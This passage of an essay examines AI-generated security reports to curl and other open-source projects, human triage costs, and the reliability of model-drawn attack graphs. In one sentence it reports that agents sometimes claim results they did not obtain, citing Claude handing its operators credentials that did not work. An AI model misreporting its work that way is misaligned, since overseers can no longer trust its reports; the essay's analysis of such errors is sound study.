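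Google responded by requiring stronger proof for certain tiers of the programme, such as a merged repair or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service for open-source software. The headline and opening of Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* suggest a ban on AI-generated reports, but the Google statement it quotes does not go that far. Google made a different complaint when it cut its standard rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser that spring. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, the company said that AI had made it easy to produce detailed reports of little value.

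### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

curl's maintainers now have much the same complaint. A bug is any behaviour that a program's developers did not intend. It is a vulnerability only if someone can use it to do harm that they could not otherwise do. Earlier in 2026, about 43 percent of the vulnerability reports to curl described what Stenberg calls "just a bug". If about 16 percent described vulnerabilities over the same months, some two-fifths described neither. Part of that remainder is probably duplicates, because many people run the same tools, and part is behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about. A report can contain no inventions and still be of no use.

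*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports how curl's maintainers judged 45 findings from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source programs for vulnerabilities. The service sent curl the findings on 5 November, each with a reproducer, meaning code that triggers the problem. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. So 41 findings (91 percent) were real problems, but only five (11 percent) were vulnerabilities.

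curl had recently raised its requirements for the lowest grade of vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of the 45 a year earlier. Stenberg allows for this and still considers the scanner "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability.

The reproducers are good evidence that curl misbehaves under certain conditions, but the maintainers still had to decide whether those conditions ever occur and whether anyone gains from them. This is a problem for the view that a step counts once someone has reproduced it. A team could reproduce all 36 ordinary bugs and add them to an attack graph, but none of those steps would help an intruder.

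The finding that was completely wrong could have done the most damage. It described the problem backwards, and the recommended fix would have replaced correct code with code that had the reported vulnerability. A maintainer can expose a fabricated function by searching for it, but rejecting this finding required understanding why the existing code was right.

Many of the exaggerated reports rest on sequences of actions or combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The equivalent in an attack graph would be a step whose preconditions never hold. Suppose flaw B in the two-machine network is real, but can be exploited only if the database's owner has switched on two settings that nobody uses together. A lookup in the CVE catalogue would confirm that the flaw exists. A model might describe the flaw accurately, including both settings, but the step would still be impossible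 on this database.

In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which can let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading data to it. The report came with a complete test environment, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours. But an attack depends on so many conditions, including the exact layout of the computer's memory, that Stenberg expects most attempts to cause only a crash. An attack graph that marked this step only as possible would be correct, but a defender would learn little from it about the danger.

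### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe an attempt to do this sorting before maintainers see the findings. GitHub and its parent company Microsoft ran MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding vulnerabilities, on six open-source projects and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports.

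商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a trial in which a Microsoft model, MAI Cyber, scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a repair. The maintainers received a report only after these steps.

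"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so at most 5 percent of the findings became reports. The discarded findings include duplicates of real problems, so their share is not an error rate. By 15 November, the maintainers had repaired 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the repairs had reached a released version. The other 44 reports may be correct too. One of Netty's maintainers says finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and repairs depend on how much time maintainers have.

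The manual check took about two days per project. If all seven researchers worked both days, that is 84 working days in total, or nearly seven hours per report sent. If one person did the work, it is about an hour per report. Both estimates include time spent on findings that the researchers rejected. An ImageMagick maintainer used to need half an hour to an hour just to read and understand a security report, and found these reports much quicker to deal with.

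MDASH has several built-in checks. InfoQ (2026) describes separate AI agents that scan the code, debate and validate the findings, remove duplicates and try to exploit what is left. In one Microsoft test, MDASH found all 21 flaws the company had planted in a driver, with no false alarms. But iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* points out that Microsoft did not publish the system's general false alarm rate, or how many candidates MDASH had produced for the 16 CVEs announced at its launch.

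The flawless test result is consistent with the thousands of raw findings if those findings came from the first scan and later agents removed many of them. If the findings had already passed every automated stage, the test was a poor predictor of how MDASH performs on ordinary software. Either way, Microsoft and GitHub considered it necessary for people to check the findings before reporting them to maintainers.

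FORGE Lab used the same system on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, Cen Zhang (2026) reports that this work resulted in 33 CVEs and 38 merged repairs. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that give a local user full control of the machine. Like flaw B, these are useful to an intruder who already has an account on the machine. A report on the kernel can't establish whether an intruder on a particular network could get such an account.

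The share of AI findings that pass outside checking depends on the standard the checkers apply. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined the code of more than 19,000 MCP servers, programs that connect AI models to other software. They judged only 4.1 percent of the vulnerabilities AI identified to be exploitable. Of OSS Scanner's findings, 91 percent met the looser standard of pointing to some real problem.

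### Reviewers' time

Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes an estimate by Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. By March 2026, some projects were getting hundreds at once. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*, private vulnerability reports across the platform rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May.

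According to a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), curl was receiving reports in May at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were also longer and better. Stenberg wrote in his October slides that each issue takes hours to days of work and that "higher quality reports take more time". Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

Better reports can therefore mean more work. If N reports arrive, a share w of them turn out not to be vulnerabilities, and it takes t hours on average to establish this, the team spends

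N × w × t

hours on reports that were wrong about security. Take 100 reports of which 95 are fabricated, and suppose each takes 15 minutes to refute. That is about 24 hours. Now take 200 reports of which 16 percent are vulnerabilities, and suppose each of the other 168 takes two hours. That is 336 hours, although the share of reports that are wrong about security has fallen from 95 to 84 percent. The times are hypothetical, and the second batch is far more useful, since roughly half of the 168 would be bugs worth repairing.

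curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover. Since 26 October, they have handled less serious reports in public, which lets outsiders help to assess them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped accepting new reports altogether, according to SecurityWeek.

A company that scans its own code can also spend far more on reviewing the findings than on producing them. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000. Contrast Security sells security products and may have picked a striking case, but even if the scan had cost ten times as much, the review would still cost far more.

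### What improves with the model

The case for relying on stronger models has improved over the past year. Fabrication, the error that attracted most attention, has nearly disappeared at curl. The models that drafted car attacks for GARAGE differed widely in how often they invented something, and all of them have since been superseded, so GARAGE's high error rates are weak evidence about a graph drawn today. Stronger models also make checking easier. Stenberg writes that a reproducer was once a complicated part of a reporter's work, but now "it's just a prompt or two".

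However, curl does not receive unchecked model output. OSS Scanner sends a reproducer with each finding, and other reporters often do the same. A person or program that tries to reproduce an invented crash will usually find that nothing happens, and may then drop the report. The near disappearance of fabricated reports could therefore be partly due to these checks, and not only to stronger models. Separating the two causes would require counting the fabrications in the models' raw output, before any tests remove them.

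Some of the remaining errors also come from missing information, which better reasoning doesn't supply. Whether a strange combination of options matters depends on how people use curl. A model can't work out from CVE descriptions whether the web server in the two-machine network stores a password for the database.

An agent with access to the network could read the firewall's settings, search the web server for the password and try to log in. It would then be doing the outside check itself, so the team would not need a separate tool. The team would still need the record of what the agent had looked at, because agents sometimes report results they did not obtain, as Claude did when it gave its operators credentials that didn't work.

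Part of the disagreement over curl's 36 bugs is about where to set the threshold, which curl itself changed during the year. A stronger model can't settle that by itself. It could learn and apply the project's current policy, which might eliminate many of the exaggerated reports. Similarly, a security team has to decide which goals matter and how unlikely a step must be before it is removed from the graph. A model can apply such a rule only if the team has written it down.

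Reviewers are also more likely to accept errors that are plausible. A working reproducer gives a maintainer good reason to trust the rest of a report, including the part about what an attacker could do. The risk is greater when the conclusion is right, because a correct verdict can rest on wrong reasons, as it often did in Lu and colleagues' tests. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a paper that six authors wrote for the Association for Computing Machinery. They accept that the quality of AI contributions may improve with the models, but argue that a person still has to assess the additional volume.

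### Comparing model generations on one task

curl's record can't separate the effect of better models from that of different reporters, tools and rules. Giving older and newer models the same attack-graph task would come closer. Hou and colleagues' single-prompt comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, in which the newer model did only slightly better, was a small test of this kind, but it used four threat reports, and both models are now old.

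A larger study would have to use the same threat reports, network descriptions, prompts and tools for every model. The attacks should be new or unpublished, since a newer model's training data may otherwise include descriptions of them. The study should count invented steps, unsupported links, missing preconditions and omitted attacks separately, because a single accuracy score could rise when invented steps disappear even if unsupported links remain as common as before. It should also run each model with and without outside checks to show whether the checks still catch anything that the newest model misses.

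The study would also need expert reviewers who did not know which model had drawn a graph, and it would have to record how long they took and which errors they noticed. If a graph contains E errors and reviewers notice a share d of them, the number left is

E × (1 − d)

A stronger model could leave more errors in a reviewed attack graph if its errors are harder to notice. Suppose an old model makes 20 errors, mostly obvious ones, and reviewers notice 95 percent of them, so one remains. If a new model makes five errors and reviewers notice 60 percent, two remain. Nobody knows whether reviewers notice a smaller share of errors in attack graphs from stronger models, because the studies that recommend expert review did not measure that share.

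Finally, the study should report how long the paths are. If each link is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a path of n links is entirely correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

A model that gets 10 percent of links wrong would get 59 percent of five-link paths entirely right. A model that gets only 2 percent of links wrong would do about as well on 25-link paths, getting 60 percent of them entirely right. Stronger models may well draw longer paths because they can follow an attack through more machines, and a defender deciding where to block the attack needs the whole path to be right.
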